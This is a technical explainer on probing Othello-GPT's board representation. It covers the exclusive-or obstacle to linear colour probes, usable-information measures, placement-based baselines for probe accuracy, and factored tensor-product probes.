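For any disc on the board, converting between black/white and mine/theirs labels requires knowing only whose turn it is. Simple algebra shows how this dependence on turn can make a linear probe fail.

### Colour as a product

Take an occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Let c be the colour of the disc, +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

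c = m × p

There are four cases:

| To move | p | Disc | m | Colour | c | m + p | m − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | mine | +1 | black | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | +1 | theirs | −1 | white | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| White | −1 | mine | +1 | white | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | black | +1 | −2 | 0 |

Now suppose that the model stores m along a direction v in the residual stream and p along another direction u:

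h = m v + p u + noise

Here h is the activation vector and the noise is everything else in it. Each square has its own v, while u is the same for the whole board. A linear probe can read m with weights that respond to v and ignore u, and it can read p the other way round. But for any weights w,

w · h = m (w · v) + p (w · u) + noise

so the most a linear probe can get out of h is some mixture of m and p. Neither helps with colour. Suppose that Black and White are to move equally often, that a disc is "mine" as often as "theirs", and that the two are independent. The average of c × m is the average of m²p, which is just the average of p, or zero. The average of c × p is the average of m, also zero. Colour is therefore uncorrelated with m, with p and with every weighted sum of the two. The best a linear probe can do under the usual cross-entropy loss is to set these weights to zero and give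 every disc even odds of being black.

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "the disc is theirs" and "White is to move" is true. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, explains that a perceptron, an early linear classifier, can handle "and" and "or" but not exclusive-or. If the score αm + βp + b were positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones, b would have to be both positive and negative, because the scores in each pair add up to 2b. According to cybertronai's *XOR*, Minsky and Papert used this example in 1969 to argue that the perceptron was fundamentally limited.

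A linear classifier can still get three of the four cases right, for example by answering "black" only when the disc is mine and Black is to move. Training does not produce such a classifier when the four cases are balanced, because cross-entropy also penalises the confident mistake on the fourth.

A small hidden layer solves the problem. In the table, m + p is 2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, and m − p is the reverse. A ReLU keeps only positive values, so catching both signs takes two hidden units for the sum and two for the difference:

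ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − ReLU(m − p) − ReLU(p − m) = 2c

Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something like extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", then taking their exclusive-or. He called the setup "a pathological example for linear probes".

Fixing p makes colour linear again. On Black's turns c equals m, and on White's turns it equals −m, so a linear probe trained on only one player's turns succeeds, and the probes for the two players should point in opposite directions. Nanda found both results. Giving a linear probe p as an extra input would not help, because it can already read p. It needs different weights for each player's turns but has only one set.

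### What a probe that cannot read colour should score

The same algebra gives a rough prediction for the black/white probes. Emptiness does not depend on the turn, so a linear probe can still read it. If it gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of every disc, its score should be

share of squares empty + ½ × share of squares occupied

The board holds 4 + t discs after move t. Averaged over the model's 59 input moves, that is 34 discs on 64 squares, so about 47% of squares are empty and the estimate is 73.4%. Using the 46% chance score that Garg reports instead gives 73%.

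Garg's linear probe was 74.5% accurate, and those of Nanda and colleagues were between 74.4% and 75.0% accurate at every layer except the one in the first column of their results. If the best probe from Nanda and colleagues identified empty squares perfectly, it got the colour right for only 53% of discs. Li and colleagues reported accuracies between 76.9% and 79.6%. Their linear probes on the random network scored 71% to 73%, roughly what a probe would score if it could tell only whether a square was empty.

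Most of the small excess in the first two studies may come from an imbalance that the derivation assumed away. A player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one more, so "theirs" is more common than "mine". A linear probe can exploit this by reading the turn and guessing the colour of whoever moved last. To see how much this is worth, let D be the number of discs by which the last mover leads. If the players alternate, each move changes the lead as follows:

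new D = −old D + 1 + 2 × (discs flipped)

The average lead D over a game is then close to (1 + 2f)/2, where f is the average number of discs flipped per move. With f = 1, the minimum, the lead averages 1.5 discs and the probe gains about 1.2 percentage points. With f = 2, it gains about 2 points. These gains raise the predicted score to between 74.6% and 75.4%, very near what these two studies found. This is only an estimate, since it ignores passes and assumes the probe scores perfectly on empty squares.

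Li and colleagues' higher scores need a further explanation. Their probes may have used a record of who placed each disc, since a disc that has never flipped, or has flipped an even number of times, still has its original colour. Possible overlap between the games in their training and test sets may also have raised the scores. No one has tested either explanation directly on their original probes.

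### When a network stores the product too

The formula for h has no term for m × p, but a network could compute this product with the hidden units of an MLP layer and store it along a third direction. Colour would then be linearly readable alongside m and p.

Directions for the exclusive-or of two input features seem to be common in language models, even where nobody can see a use for them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks for this observation. The discussion under his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, is more mixed. One commenter tried to replicate the result on another model and got probe accuracies over 90% on each of two features but at most 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% by computing "or" instead. In the small language model Pythia-70m, the probes beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Another commenter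 suggested that a probe can detect the exclusive-or even if the network hasn't learned to compute it, because the network may represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present.

Such directions may also be faint, meaning that a probe needs large weights to read them. In the toy network studied in *Compressed Computation*, reading a plain feature took weights of up to 4, while reading the exclusive-or took weights of up to 13.3. A penalty on large weights will therefore tend to favour the plain feature. Some of Li and colleagues' extra points could come from a faint colour direction, although nobody has shown that one exists.

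Othello-GPT has no strong reason to represent colour linearly. Linear colour probes fail at every layer, so no layer writes colour into the residual stream in an easily readable linear form. By Nanda's estimate, the relative board already takes up about 128 of the stream's 512 dimensions, two per square. A separate colour direction for each square would use up to 64 more, for a variable that the model can do without.

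Marks warns, based on his result, that if one feature never varies in the training data, a probe cannot distinguish the other feature from the exclusive-or of the two. Nanda trained his Othello probe only on Black's turns, so whose turn it was never varied, and he also had to run the probe on White's turns.

### Which changes of label matter

Write the label of a square as a list y of three numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose that a linear readout W recovers it, so that y ≈ Wh. Now recode the labels with a fixed matrix A, the same for every position. Then

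Ay ≈ (AW)h

and AW is just another linear readout. If A has an inverse, the argument also runs backwards, so a fixed, reversible linear recoding can neither create nor destroy linear readability. Swapping the names "mine" and "theirs" throughout only reorders the probe's weight vectors. Nanda used another such recoding when he turned his probe's three directions per square into two, one for "mine" minus "theirs" and one for "empty" minus the average of the others. He lost nothing, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the softmax unchanged.

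Some fixed recodings are linear in only one direction. A number that is +1 for mine, 0 for empty and −1 for theirs is a linear function of the three-part label. Recovering the label from the number is not linear, because "empty" is one minus the square of that number.

The change from relative labels to colours uses a different matrix on different inputs. On Black's turns it leaves the labels alone, and on White's turns it swaps "mine" and "theirs". Each of these is harmless, but a single linear probe has to serve both, and in the balanced case the best it can do is their average:

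| Relative label | Black's turns | White's turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | white | half black, half white |
| theirs | white | black | half black, half white |
| empty | empty | empty | empty |

The average preserves whether a square is empty but loses all information about disc colour. Reading the table in the other direction also shows how relabelling the discs raised the linear probes' accuracy from 75% to over 99%.

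A recoding that depends on the input can therefore create linear readability, so a probe's success on recoded labels should be treated with some suspicion. If we label each input by whether its activation is positive or negative along any chosen direction in a network with random weights, a linear probe will be perfect, but the result will mean nothing because the labels came from the activations. A recoding could cause a similar problem less obviously by doing most of the difficult computation itself.

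The mine/theirs recoding can explain little of the linear probe's success. It uses one bit per position, whose turn it is, and applies the same swap to all 64 squares. That bit holds no information about which discs have flipped, so the model must have computed that itself. The probe result would be weaker evidence about the model if the recoding had more freedom, or if a researcher had found it by trying a great many.

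### Information and usable information

None of this changes how much information the activations contain. Anyone who knows p can work out c from m, or m from c. Apart from noise, h determines the colour of the disc, yet a linear probe on h recovers nothing about that colour.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a measure that captures the difference. First choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of a target Y given an input X is the lowest average log loss that any predictor f in the family can reach:

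H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[X](Y), over all f in V

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement over predicting without the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's ordinary mutual information. A smaller family can leave some of that information out of reach. For a disc in the balanced case, ignoring noise, the figures are:

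| Target | All predictors | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| m (mine or theirs) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| p (whose turn) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| c (black or white) | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. V-information is therefore never negative. Enlarging the family never raises the best loss. For numerical targets, if the predictors are linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, V-information is the R² of a linear regression times the variance of the target. In the example, R² for colour is zero.

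Computation can also increase V-information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message whose public key is known. In principle the ciphertext determines the plaintext, so both have the same Shannon information about the message's topic. But a language-processing program with limited computing power can extract almost nothing about the topic from the ciphertext and plenty from the plaintext, so decrypting the message increases the usable information. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the processing as making existing information more usable without creating any.

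Othello-GPT's layers gradually transform the move list into a representation from which a linear probe can read the board. That representation encodes whether each piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. A black/white probe instead targets the piece's absolute colour, which the layers never make linearly readable.

### Does the model store whose turn it is?

The formula for h assumes that the model represents p as well as m. Baldwin tested this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. He trained a model with the original architecture on five million random games, then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which colour would play next. The probes quickly passed 99% accuracy, and the directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were nearly exact opposites, as expected if a single ±1 variable encodes whose turn it is.

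The model's information about whose turn it is need not be just the parity of the move number, which indicates the wrong player after a pass. Garg found that the original Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, so the model must usually work out from the moves that a player has been skipped.

Passes also cause a small problem with some of the labels. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "theirs" by whether the move number was odd or even, while Baldwin used the player whose turn it was. If the model follows the actual player, the odd/even labels are reversed for every disc after a pass. Passes are most common late in the game, so this could explain some of the drop in probe accuracy there.

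Baldwin then edited the turn by adding the "black to play" direction, with a large coefficient, to the residual stream after layer 1 in a position where White was to play. The model's predictions became almost exactly the legal moves for Black, except that two illegal moves were as probable as the legal ones. The board probes showed that the edit did not change the represented board at first, but that over the next few layers the model rebuilt it from the other player's point of view and got some squares wrong, which explains these predictions.

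The edits still gave a fairly coherent board when Baldwin made them as late as layer 3, though later layers needed stronger edits. The edits worked badly in the first several moves of a game but worked consistently after that.

The formula describes what a probe can read at one layer, but not how the model computes it. If m and p were independent numbers in the stream, changing p would affect neither m nor the predictions, because the relative board determines the legal moves regardless of who is Black. The edit changes the predictions because the early layers use the turn to compute the relative board.

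The alternating attention heads, which *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found even in a one-layer model, suggest how the turn might enter the computation. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the dot product of two vectors, one computed at each position. If both vectors encode whose turn it is, the product can be high when the same player is to move at both positions and low otherwise. Attention could then do the multiplication that a linear probe can't, and sort the earlier moves into "mine" and "theirs". This reading is plausible, but the paper does not trace the mechanism.

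Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can separate legal moves from moves that only the opponent could make. This is weaker evidence that the model stores whose turn it is than it may look, because the two kinds of move differ on the relative board, and a model could tell them apart using that board alone.

### Is linearity in the eye of the beholder?

If changing the labels can make a representation linear, then perhaps linearity reflects the researcher's choice of labels more than the network. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, using the example of a neuron that represents the square of the distance between two objects. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

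The distance example is much milder than the Othello one. Suppose that distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A straight line fitted to the squared distance then predicts the distance with an R² of 0.94, and a linear classifier can tell perfectly whether the distance is above some threshold. Squaring positive numbers changes their spacing but keeps their order, whereas multiplying by the turn reverses the order on every other move, which leaves no linear relationship for a probe to find. A researcher whose labels are slightly unnatural will often still get a good score, and may not notice that the labels are the problem.

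One reply to the objection is that later layers read the residual stream through fixed weights, so the natural variable is the one those weights extract. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. A feature is linearly represented if the network writes it into the activations along a direction, and linearly accessible if the next layer can recover it, to a given precision, with a linear readout. Accessibility therefore concerns the network's own next step, whatever the researcher calls the feature.

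The evidence from Othello supports the reply well. Neuron 1393, which led Nanda to the relative labels, applies one fixed set of weights to its input. With fixed colours, it would need one pattern for Black's turns and the reverse for White's. The vector edits also support the reply, since one fixed "mine" vector works on both players' turns. A researcher can still describe all this in terms of black and white, but the description has to mention the turn at every step.

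The reply does less for the gravity example. Newton's law divides by the squared distance:

F = G m₁m₂ / d²

where m₁ and m₂ are now the masses of the objects. A layer that multiplied its inputs would do best with 1/d², which is not a linear function of d² either. A network might instead work with logarithms, so that the multiplication becomes addition:

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log d

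On a log scale, the choice between distance and squared distance makes no difference for a linear probe, because log d² = 2 log d. Which of these variables is natural depends on how the particular network computes the force, so a researcher would have to examine the network as well as the force law.

Even a complete account of the later layers would not single out one variable. Those layers can read a variable equally well after any reversible linear recoding, so the account could never show that the "real" variable is "mine" and not "theirs". Different parts of a network may also need different variables. One part might use squared distance to compute a force while another uses plain distance to compute a travel time, and both would then be natural features of the same network.

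## How much of the score disc placement alone explains

Identifying the empty squares and guessing every disc's colour already gives about 73% accuracy, so a raw accuracy of 75% or 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well something much simpler than the model could do. In October 2026, Garg measured this for the original Othello-GPT, using predictors that receive a summary of the moves and none of the model's activations.

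### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a restricted set of facts about the input, O. The ceiling is the best score it can reach from the full input, I. The headroom is the distance between them. For a numerical target T, Garg defines them as

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known. Each is the R² of the best possible predictor. For categories such as disc labels, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score of a probe is then

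U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe matches the floor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. A probe can also score below the floor. Its accuracy can be evidence that the activations contain anything beyond O only if it beats the floor.

Garg applies the method to several published probes, including some that read a place's coordinates from its name, and usually has to assume a ceiling of 1. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because anyone who replays the moves gets the board. (Unrecorded forfeits don't matter, since the rules determine when a player must forfeit.) The formula then simplifies to

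U = 1 − (probe error / floor error)

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the same form of formula but divided by a probe's error on randomly shuffled labels. With Garg's floor, a U of 0.9 means the probe makes a tenth as many errors as the simple predictor, and a negative U means it makes more errors than that predictor.

### Three summaries that ignore flips

Garg built three summaries of the game, each containing the one before:

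1. The move number and the position of the square.
2. Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far the square is from the last move.
3. Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did (relative to the player to move), and how many moves ago.

None of them simulates flips. The third amounts to the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped. After the opening f5, f6, e6, that board differs from the real one only on e5, which started white and is now black. Errors build up as more discs flip. A trained predictor can do a little better than copying the placements because it also receives the square's position and the disc's age. It can learn, for example, that a disc in a corner never flips, since nothing can trap it.

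For each summary, Garg trained linear models, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, then used whichever did best on a separate set of games as the floor. The floors and probes used the same 1,000 random games, with eight positions from each. Garg split the data by game, which avoids the possible overlap between training and test sets in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The table gives the floors and the resulting values of U for Garg's probes, whose accuracies were 74.5% (linear black/white), 89.2% (nonlinear black/white) and 98.6% (linear relative):

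| Summary | Floor, black/white | U, linear black/white | U, nonlinear black/white | Floor, relative | U, linear relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus who placed the disc, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The first floor agrees with the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got from almost the same information.

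The last row is easy to check by hand:

- Linear black/white: (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.28
- Nonlinear black/white: (0.892 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.46
- Linear relative: (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93

These values differ slightly from the published ones because the floors in the table are rounded. The headroom is only about 0.2, so even a small change in the floor affects them. A black/white floor of 0.804 instead of 0.80 gives the published −0.30 and 0.45.

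With black/white labels, the placement record gets about 12.5 of the 64 squares wrong. The linear black/white probe gets about 16 wrong, the nonlinear black/white probe about 7, and the linear relative probe about 1.

### A probe that does worse than remembering who placed each disc

The linear black/white probe is less accurate than a predictor that remembers who placed each disc and ignores every flip, so its score cannot be evidence that the model tracks flips. Measured against only the first summary, the same probe recovers a third of the headroom, which looks like weak evidence for a board representation. Garg recommends choosing the summaries before looking at any probe scores, and reporting the whole series when no single baseline is obviously right. The relative probe scores well by this method, with U above 0.9 against all three summaries.

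The nonlinear probe scores well above the floor with the same labels, so a negative U for the linear probe does not mean that the activations contain less information than the placement record. The comparison is also a little unfair to the linear probe, because the best black/white floor comes from decision trees, which are nonlinear. Garg therefore repeated the analysis with linear predictors throughout. The black/white floor fell to 0.762 and U rose to −0.07, so the linear probe still did no better than placement alone.

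Garg also trained linear probes on the placement summary and the activations together, which is called conditional probing. Adding the activations barely changed accuracy on black/white labels (0.767, against 0.768 for the summary alone). On relative labels, it raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989, removing nearly all the remaining error. So the activations give a linear probe useful information beyond the placement summary only when the labels are relative.

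The choice of frame affects the linear floors, which are 0.76 for black/white labels and 0.80 for relative labels. The best floors are nearly equal for the two labellings, as expected, because the move number almost always determines whose turn it is. The linear floors probably differ because of the exclusive-or problem. Garg's summary records who placed each disc relative to the player to move, so a linear predictor can use it directly to predict "mine" and "theirs". Predicting colour requires multiplying that record by the turn, which decision trees can do but linear predictors can't.

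A linear black/white probe would not distinguish Othello-GPT, which works out flips, from a model that stores who placed each disc, in relative form, and never works out flips. Going by the linear floors, the probe would score about 0.76 on the model without flips, and it scores 0.745 on Othello-GPT. With relative labels, the scores would be about 0.80 and 0.986, and the difference would be obvious.

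Changing the frame therefore changes both the score and what it is evidence for. With black/white labels, a linear probe mostly measures whether the model represents which squares are empty. With relative labels, the probe also measures whether the model has computed the flips.

Garg writes that placement alone explains the black/white probe's accuracy. Placement would be enough to produce that score, but the probe may not use placement at all. The estimate in the previous section reached roughly the same score from empty squares and whose turn it is, with no record of who placed which disc.

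### Empty squares flatter every probe

About 46% of the squares in Garg's sample are empty, so always answering "empty" scores 0.46. The third summary identifies all of these squares, so its only errors are in the colours of the discs. On occupied squares, the floor is only 64% accurate with black/white labels and 65% with relative ones, where a coin toss would get 50%. The overall floor is therefore about 0.81 (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64), which matches the table to within rounding.

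On the same occupied squares, predictors using the first summary are 39% or 40% accurate, depending on the labels, and those using the second are 47% accurate. Both do worse than a coin flip because neither summary includes a full list of occupied squares, so the predictors label many discs "empty".

Garg gives these figures for the floors but not for the probes. If a probe gets every empty square right, its accuracy on discs follows from its total score. Nanda and colleagues' probe for emptiness was 98.9% accurate, so this assumption is safe to within a point or so. Any mistakes on empty squares would make the true figure for discs slightly higher.

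| Predictor | All squares | Occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, black/white | 74.5% | about 53% |
| Placement without flips, black/white | 80% | 64% |
| Nonlinear probe, black/white | 89.2% | about 80% |
| Linear probe, relative | 98.6% | about 97% |

On occupied squares, the two linear probes are about 44 points apart, compared with 24 on the whole board. The black/white probe is barely better than guessing a disc's colour at random, although its raw score could suggest that it can read most of the board.

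U mostly corrects for this when measured against the third summary. An empty square that both the floor and the probe get right adds no errors to either, so the ratio of their errors doesn't change. U doesn't correct for this when measured against the first summary, because that summary doesn't show which squares are empty, and this is how the linear black/white probe gets its 0.33.

Easily predicted squares have raised probe scores in chess too. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tried to reconstruct the board from an early layer of a chess model that contained very little board information. The F1 score was 0.01 without the pieces still on their starting squares and 0.52 with them, because early in a game the position in the text is enough to guess where those pieces are. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing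 Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) probed chess networks with random weights and reported F1 scores of about 0.82 on blank squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 on the various pieces.

### How far the floor could rise

The floor depends on which summaries the researcher allows. Garg's third summary is the richest one tested without flips, and adding a rough heuristic for flips would raise the floor and lower every U. Each prediction also uses facts about only one square, although the neighbouring discs are good evidence of whether a disc has flipped.

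Such heuristics can be simple. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one that Lin and colleagues found. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron pushes the represented state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule checks only the last move and which squares are occupied, so it must sometimes be wrong, but a summary could include hundreds of such rules without replaying the game. In the retrained model from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, relative probes were already 90.8% accurate after one layer. That is about half of the headroom above Garg's floor, so a decent approximation to flips seems to take little computation.

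If Othello-GPT itself gets the board from a large collection of local rules, then including those rules in the floor would hide the computation that the probe is meant to detect. The rules may not fully explain how the model tracks the board, since the same paper cites work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit simple rules. In any case, the relative result has a wide margin. A heuristic would have to predict 97.2% of squares correctly to bring its U down to 0.5, and a predictor that accurate would be hard to dismiss as a surface summary.

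Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so the values of U are also lower bounds. This matters most for the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues got 98.7% from a nonlinear black/white probe trained on far more data. That score would give a U of about 0.93 against Garg's floor, so the published 0.45 probably reflects a shortage of data more than anything missing from the model.

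More data does not lift the linear black/white probe above the floor set by disc placement alone. Nanda and colleagues' best score was 75.0%, and the highest published score, Li and colleagues' 79.6%, is just short of that floor. These comparisons are rough because each study tested its probes on different positions.

### What a random network leaves uncontrolled

Li and colleagues' linear black/white probes beat the random-network baseline by up to 7 points but do no better than the placement floor. The random network is the weaker baseline because its weights mix the moves together, so a probe recovers little beyond which squares are empty. Beating it shows that training made some information easier to read, but that information could be who placed each disc. A probe would have to beat the placement floor to rule this out.

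A random network can still show that a probe has the wrong target. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules and an untrained copy of it. The two networks' probe scores were within 0.036 of each other on every property, and on drug-likeness they were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the paper concludes that the probes were insensitive to what training had achieved. Linear black/white probes on Othello-GPT have much the same problem.

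Random networks also vary. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models of brain recordings, found that two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. A placement floor doesn't use a random network, so it avoids this variation, and a researcher can compute it without access to the model.

However, the floor does not fully control for what the probe can compute. A powerful probe might read the placement of every disc from the activations and work out some of the flips on its own, while Garg's floor predictors, which use one square at a time, could not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address this problem by training the probe on random labels, which it has to learn on its own. They call a probe selective if it does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.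 *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that surface features allow. For Othello, the concern applies mainly to the nonlinear black/white probe, since the relative probe has no hidden layer that could work out flips.

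## How probe directions relate within a board and between rule sets

The linear probes for Othello-GPT are 64 separate classifiers, one per square, with three weight vectors each, so a whole board takes 192 directions in the residual stream. The method does not connect the direction for "mine" on e5 with the direction for "mine" on e6. The probes could be equally accurate on a model that stored 192 unrelated facts and on one that combined a code for squares with a code for discs, so high accuracy does not show how the model organises the board.

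Li and colleagues found a rough board grid in their probes' weights, an early sign of organisation. Using separate probes makes such relations harder to see but does not remove them, and later researchers looked for them directly.

### Splitting the board into squares and colours

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, May 2026) describes a probe with some of these relations built in. The probe uses the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to store structured objects in vectors. An object consists of roles and fillers, such as the positions in a sentence and the words that occupy them, each with its own vector. Multiplying every number in a role's vector by every number in its filler's vector gives a grid of products that records the pairing. The sum of these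 grids over all the pairs represents the object.

In Othello, the squares are the roles and the relative labels mine, theirs and empty are the fillers (the paper calls them colours for short). The probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each colour, and a linear map M that turns the activation vector h into a "binding matrix" B. It then scores a colour on a square as follows:

B = M(h)

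score = r · B · f

All three scores for e5 use the same r, and all 64 scores for "mine" use the same f.

A board with two squares shows how this works. Let the square vectors be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and let the colour vectors be (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for theirs and (−1, 0) for empty. The first number separates discs from empty squares, and the second separates the two players. If square 1 holds my disc and square 2 holds my opponent's, the sum of the two grids is

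B = [1 1; 1 −1]

with one row per square. Multiplying by r₁ picks out the row (1, 1), and multiplying that by the three colour vectors gives 2 for mine, 0 for theirs and −1 for empty. For square 2 the scores are 0, 2 and −1. The highest score is correct both times.

The square vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If r₂ is (0.6, 0.8) instead, it overlaps with r₁, and each square's reading includes some of the signal from the other square's disc. The correct colour still scores higher on both squares, 2.0 to 1.2. A probe can therefore fit 64 squares into fewer than 64 dimensions, though with narrower margins.

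Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained a probe that reached 99% accuracy at layer 7 with 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours. It has 56,582 parameters, while the linear probes have 98,304. They also tried a version that splits each square into a row and a column, with eight row vectors and eight column vectors. With eight dimensions each for rows and columns, this version has 65,670 parameters and is also almost perfectly accurate.

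The probe needs at least two colour dimensions because there are three labels, and this would be true for any network. With only one colour dimension, r · B is a single number t, and each colour's score is t × f. The colour with the largest f scores highest when t is positive and the one with the smallest f scores highest when t is negative, so the remaining colour can never score highest. In the trained probe, one axis of the colour vectors separates empty from occupied squares and the other separates mine from theirs.

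### The layout of the square vectors

The geometry of the square vectors resembles that of the board. For each square with n neighbours on the board, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found the n squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were neighbours of the square, and most of the others shared a row, column or diagonal with it. They also found that the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the cosine similarity of their vectors with an R² of 0.54.

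Some of this geometry could come from the probe's design or from the statistics of Othello boards, where nearby discs often belong to the same player. The paper tests both possibilities with control probes. A probe trained on the model's activations for boards with randomly coloured squares gave an R² of 0.03. Another probe, trained on real boards but with the model's activations replaced by a random vector for each combination of square and colour, gave an R² of 0.24. So the board statistics account for part of the pattern, and the model's activations seem to account for the rest.

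The baselines matter here because the factors are not unique. Stretching or shearing all the square vectors together, and adjusting M to compensate, changes the angles between them but leaves every score the same. A picture of these vectors therefore shows one of many equivalent solutions, and the training procedure helps determine which. In the full-sized row-and-column version, for example, the row vectors came out nearly perpendicular, with no sign that row 1 is closer to row 2 than to row 8. The gap between 0.54 and 0.24 is better evidence than the picture because the same kind of probe produced both numbers.

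### Does equal accuracy favour either description?

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure. Their main evidence is that they could recover the linear probes from the factored probe. Because r · B · f is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, each square-colour pair gives one direction in the residual stream. These directions matched the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly with 64 dimensions for squares, and still closely with 56.

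However, any set of linear probes can also be converted into a factored probe by giving each square its own dimension, so the full-sized factored probe adds nothing to the linear probes. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board in factored form. A smaller factored probe is a linear probe with restricted weights. Equal accuracy between the two kinds of probe therefore cannot show that the factored description is the truer one.

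The interventions don't decide the matter either, because adding the ordinary linear directions worked as well as editing B. To change a disc by editing B, the researchers replaced the old colour's contribution with the new one's, then translated the change back into the residual stream. Over 1,000 held-out positions, the model's predictions had almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. The near-zero errors slightly overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers tried a range of strengths on each position.

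The evidence for shared structure would be better if the factored probe succeeded where its restrictions should reduce accuracy. Its smaller parameter count is weak evidence, because most of the saving comes from removing a redundancy in the linear probes. Nanda found when he reduced his own probe that two directions per square are enough, which cuts the linear probes from 98,304 parameters to 65,536. The factored probe saves only another 14%.

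Comparing the factored probe with ordinary compression is more informative. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced the table of 192 linear directions with its best approximation of a given rank, in which every direction is a mixture of a smaller number of shared ones. This approximation was only 85% accurate with about as many parameters as the factored probe, and it needed one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The test somewhat favours the factored probe, because that probe was trained for accuracy, while the approximation was chosen only to stay as close as possible to the original weights.

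Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer evidence from outside Othello. They worked in the opposite direction, predicting a network's activations from roles and fillers. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, they replaced the real hidden state with the predicted one, and the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as roles, the predictions explained more than 60% of the variance in three large language models' activations and more than 90% in three text-embedding models.

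Zhang and McCoy then calculated linear probes from each fit, without training them. These largely matched the trained probes and did poorly in the same cases. The subject and object probes used the same word vectors, which suggests that the language models use related codes for a word in either position.

A list with a separate vector for every pair of word and position could fit these activations at least as well, so the good fit alone does not favour factoring. However, a factored description also predicts the vectors for pairs left out of training, which a list cannot do. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left out some pairs of role and filler and found that the fit generalised to them. The equivalent test in Othello would be to train a factored probe only on positions without, say, an opponent's disc on c3, then check whether it recognises one there.

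### Deleting a square's directions

The model might also store the same board more than once. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025) tested this with linear probes. The researchers trained one for each square on 50,000 games, using the residual stream after layer 5 (counting from zero) and the relative labels. These probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. For each square, the researchers then zeroed the activations' components along the two directions that separate the three labels and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random. They conclude that the model's representation of the board is unique.

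The size of the drop is striking because a new classifier can often still beat chance after the first deletion, as noted in *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced repeated deletion and retraining. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues, restated in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), gives the condition for complete removal. If the average activation is the same for every label, the best linear predictor ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. A new probe at chance level therefore suggests that deleting two directions made the three averages nearly equal.

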